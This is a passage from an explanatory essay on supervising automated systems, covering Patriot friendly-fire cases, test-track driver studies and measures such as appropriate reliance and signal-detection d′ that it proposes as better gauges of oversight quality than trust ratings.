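Something similar happened with the Patriot, an American missile defence system that could fire automatically under human supervision. Razin and Alexander recount that in the 2003 Iraq war it intercepted all nine ballistic missiles it engaged. It also shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. The operators had the time and means to examine the tracks and stop both engagements. Their training had taught them to trust the system instead of questioning unusual reports, and Razin and Alexander think its earlier successes added to their confidence.

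Nine interceptions are evidence that a system can hit missiles. Telling a missile from a friendly aircraft is a different contract, and the interceptions are little evidence that the system can fulfil it. The army's tests had included a few intercept flights against aircraft, tens of passes by live aircraft and hundreds of simulated ones. The war involved tens of thousands of friendly flights, many with features that the tests had lacked. Razin and Alexander stress that many factors contributed, so the case illustrates how overtrust can kill but doesn't show how much it contributed here.

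### Drivers who saw the obstacle and waited

Victor and colleagues (2018) ran three test-track experiments with 106 drivers for *Automation Expectation Mismatch*. In two of them, with 76 drivers, the car would neither brake nor warn the driver when it met an obstacle, so the driver needed to step in. Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) later analysed these 76 drivers' reactions second by second in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*.

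The participants supervised a Volvo that followed another car at up to 70 km/h. A safety driver in the back seat simulated the automation. Participants were told, through written instructions or classroom training, that the system had limits and that they might have to react, for example to objects in the lane. They received a reminder if they looked away for too long. Thirty of them also had to keep their hands on the wheel.

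After half an hour without incident, the car in front swerved out of the lane to reveal a garbage bag or an inflatable car about 60 metres ahead, roughly three seconds away. Twenty-one of the 76 drivers hit the object while looking at it, and some never put their hands on the wheel. Drivers who had to hold the wheel crashed about as often as the rest.

Afterwards the drivers rated from 1 to 7 how much they had trusted the automation to handle the situation. *How do we know the driver is in the loop* (Ljung Aust, 2020) plots these ratings for the 21 drivers who crashed and the 55 who did not. Only drivers who reported high trust crashed, and Pipkorn and colleagues found that high-trust drivers generally reacted later than the others or not at all. They also cite a related analysis in which 95% of those who crashed said they had expected the car to act, despite having been told otherwise.

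This is the best evidence that a trust rating can indicate danger, but it has an important weakness. The drivers gave the rating after the event, so they might well have inferred how much they had trusted the car from whether they had swerved or just sat and watched the collision. Some drivers who reported high trust also avoided the object.

In the half-hour before the obstacle appeared, 70% of the drivers who went on to crash had paid little visual attention to the road ahead. Although they were looking at the obstacle when it mattered, their earlier gaze had given some warning that many were not supervising closely.

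In a study from the Safe-D National UTC, a transport research centre in the United States, 36 drivers encountered a box in their lane. They too glanced at the box, and most did nothing. Their inaction was harmless because this time the car braked or steered around the box by itself. An observer who measured only the drivers' trust, gaze and hands could not have distinguished this experiment from the one in which 21 people crashed, because the difference was in the car.

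### What calibrated trust leaves out

Overtrust explains the crashes at the test track, but correcting it would not be enough to make a fleet safe. Suppose the supervisor's delivery robots fail on 5% of crossings and her trust in them is perfectly calibrated at 95%. They make 600 crossings an hour, so about 30 will go wrong. If she cannot tell which 30, her thirty reviews will catch 1.5 of them on average. If every failure came with a visible sign, such as water on a sensor, the same thirty reviews could catch them all, even though her trust would still be 95%.

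She also needs enough time. At the test track, a car braking hard from 70 km/h (at 7 metres per second squared) needs about 27 metres to stop. That leaves 33 of the 60 metres, or 1.7 seconds, for the driver to notice the object, realise that the car will not react and press the pedal. If she waits two seconds to see what the automation does, she can no longer avoid the object by braking, even if her estimate of the chance that the car will react is exactly right. Someone who oversees forty robots and has to find the right camera first would need far more than 1.7 seconds.

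Trust also concerns what the *supervisor* stands to lose. The 2% threshold for skipping a $2 check on a payment counts only the $100 that a mistake would cost her hospital. If the same mistake costs a supplier a further $9,900, the threshold that counts both losses is 0.02%. Even well-calibrated trust won't reflect the supplier's loss unless she cares about the supplier or somebody makes her pay for it. The people harmed may also have no say in how far the supervisor trusts the system, as was true of the aircrew whom the Patriot killed.

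### Can trust be built in?

Defence organisations have argued over what to do about this because they have to decide whether to field systems that other people will operate. Tate, at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit that advises the US government, argues that it is not useful to talk about trust as one thing. A commander needs justified confidence before authorising a system. An operator needs to know when to rely on it. The public wants reassurance, which may come from quite different evidence. When American Airlines brought back the Boeing 737 Max after its grounding, it publicised that the captain's wife and the first officer's mother were on the first flight. This might have reassured passengers, but it was irrelevant to a regulator.

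Tate also argues that developers cannot design and test trust into a system, but they can make the system trustworthy. He defines a trustworthy system by three conditions: it dependably does what it should when people use it correctly, it dependably avoids doing harm when they do, and the people it is meant to work with dependably use it correctly. A self-driving car that demands sudden action from a driver after hours of boredom fails the third condition, however good its software is.

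He proposes *assurance* in place of trust. A system is assured when the relevant authority has enough justified confidence in its trustworthiness to permit its use in a stated context. The developer must argue explicitly, with evidence, for each of the three conditions. The confidence required depends on the possible harm, including harm to people who never agreed to rely on the system.

In 2023 the US Department of Defense and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute launched the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation (CaTE), which develops methods for assessing whether AI systems are trustworthy and whether their users trust them to the right degree. Razin and Alexander, who both work on defence testing, argue that testers should aim for calibrated trust instead of the highest possible trust, that they cannot assess it without the actual users, and that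 they should assess it more than once because both the users and the system change. They add that vendors generally have an interest in maximising trust, so somebody else should check it.

The two positions are closer than they look. Tate accepts that an operator's reliance has to suit the system. Measuring calibrated trust also requires measuring trustworthiness. But once testers have measured trustworthiness, an authority can base its decision directly on that. Measuring trust would then mainly help to predict whether operators will use the system correctly, which is Tate's third condition. Because ratings predict behaviour weakly, testers would usually learn more by watching operators use the system.

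### Measuring oversight directly

One alternative is to score *appropriate reliance*, which means accepting a system's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. In *Cognitive Performance Under AI Advice*, the criterion is that reliance should change with the quality of the recommendation. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) gives a reason to keep appropriate reliance separate from trust: someone can trust a system greatly just because it agrees with her, without assessing its advice.

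Küper and colleagues measured doctors' reliance on an AI with two rates. The doctors switched to the AI's answer in 10.0% of the cases where they had been wrong and it was right, and kept their own answer in 85.6% of the cases where they had been right and it was wrong. Two rates are more informative than one, but they do not measure how much harm each kind of mistake does.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu, Hartline and Hullman, 2024) measures the mistakes on a common scale. It defines reliance as the probability of following the AI's recommendation, and compares the person with two ideal decision-makers who have the same information. The first makes the best possible use of that information. The second does too, but must follow the AI exactly as often as the person does. The gap in performance between the first and the second is the loss from relying on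 the AI too much or too little. The gap between the second and the person is the loss from following the AI on the wrong occasions.

The dermatologists' figures can illustrate the split if we assume, unrealistically, an ideal doctor who always knows who is right.

| In the 1,953 disagreements | Correct final answers |
|---|---|
| Ideal doctor | 1,953 |
| Ideal doctor who may switch only 221 times, as the real ones did | 790 |
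| Real doctors | 626 |

By this measure, the doctors lost 1,163 correct answers by switching too rarely and 164 by switching in the wrong cases. A fair benchmark would use only the information available from the images and the AI's advice, so the real losses are smaller. The method can also weight some errors more heavily than others, which matters because missing a melanoma is much worse than ordering an unnecessary biopsy.

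For a supervisor who stops actions instead of taking advice, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, propose treating monitoring as *signal detection*, in which a person has to pick out signs of trouble from everything else she sees. The standard measure of how well she can do this is

*d*′ = *z*(share of bad actions she stops) − *z*(share of good actions she stops)

where *z* converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. Suppose someone plants 20 bad actions among 200 good ones. Ana stops 16 of the bad actions and 10 of the good, which gives a *d*′ of 2.5. Beth stops 18 of the bad and 90 of the good, for a *d*′ of 1.4. Beth catches more, but only because she stops nearly half of everything.

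The formula also helps explain why trust is such a weak indicator of the quality of oversight. Trust mostly affects how readily a supervisor steps in, while *d*′ measures how well she can tell good actions from bad. If Ana came to trust the robots more and stopped only 1% of good actions, with her *d*′ unchanged, she would stop about 56% of the bad ones instead of 80%. Her trust rating might show that she had become less ready to step in, but it would not show that she was better than Beth at telling good actions from bad.

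Drivers have to notice a problem in time, so Pipkorn and colleagues recorded when each driver first looked surprised, touched the wheel, steered and braked. Those who crashed were generally later at every step. Timing each step is more useful than measuring a single reaction time because it separates drivers who notice late from those who notice and then wait. For a fleet, the share of interventions that come too late matters more than the average reaction time, which could be two seconds even if one response in ten takes five.

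Gaube and colleagues define oversight as effective if it makes harm less likely and less severe. People can achieve this by taking over when a system reaches its limits, by detecting its errors, or, most ambitiously, by working with it so that the pair does better than either alone. They say the information must first be available, and the overseer must notice it, interpret it correctly, and have the authority and skill to act on it. A workable action must also exist. If she has a 50% chance of looking at the right moment, an 80% chance of understanding what she sees and a 50% chance of acting in time, she will prevent only a fifth of failures. Changing how much she trusts the system would mainly change her chance of looking at the right moment.

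They also separate live supervision from slower kinds, such as a developer who looks for patterns over weeks or a compliance officer who can demand changes. The slower kinds may be the only practical ones for a large fleet. Gaube and colleagues applied their template for documenting oversight to hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they found that two people shared a responsibility in a way that might lead neither to exercise it. They did not measure whether using the template reduces harm, which would be difficult because serious harm is rare and nobody can observe what would have happened without the overseer.

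| Measure | What testers need | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Trust rating | A questionnaire | Weakly related to behaviour |
| Appropriate reliance | The person's own answer, the system's answer and the correct one | Counts all mistakes equally |
| Decision-theoretic loss | The same, plus the cost of each mistake and an ideal to compare with | The ideal can be hard to calculate |
| Planted errors | Realistic errors that do no damage | People may recognise the test |
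| Time to intervene | A precise record of events and reactions | Staged emergencies are few and expensive |
| Reduction in harm | Accident records and a fair comparison | Too slow and rare to guide daily decisions |

### What trust ratings are still good for

A low trust rating is probably more useful than a high one because it can warn of what Parasuraman and Riley called disuse. The dermatologists who trusted the AI less accepted less of its good advice, and a participant in *Show me the evidence* said, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". *Adjust for Trust* (2025) proposes to test whether trust reported after one decision predicts how a person treats the AI's advice on the next one. If it does, a system could respond before the person rejects advice she needs.

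Comparing trust ratings with other evidence can also point to a problem without identifying it. If a supervisor's trust in one robot drops while its log shows nothing unusual, she may have seen something that the log does not record. If her trust stays high while the log shows more problems, she may not have noticed them.

The question should be as specific as possible. Drivers asked "How much do you trust this car?" may answer based on the past half-hour. If they are asked "What will it do if there is a bag in the lane?", they have to make a prediction that an examiner can mark right or wrong, and nearly all the drivers who crashed had got that prediction wrong. Even this question might not have identified them beforehand, because they had been told about the car's limits in the instructions. Many could perhaps have answered correctly in a classroom and still waited for the car to brake.
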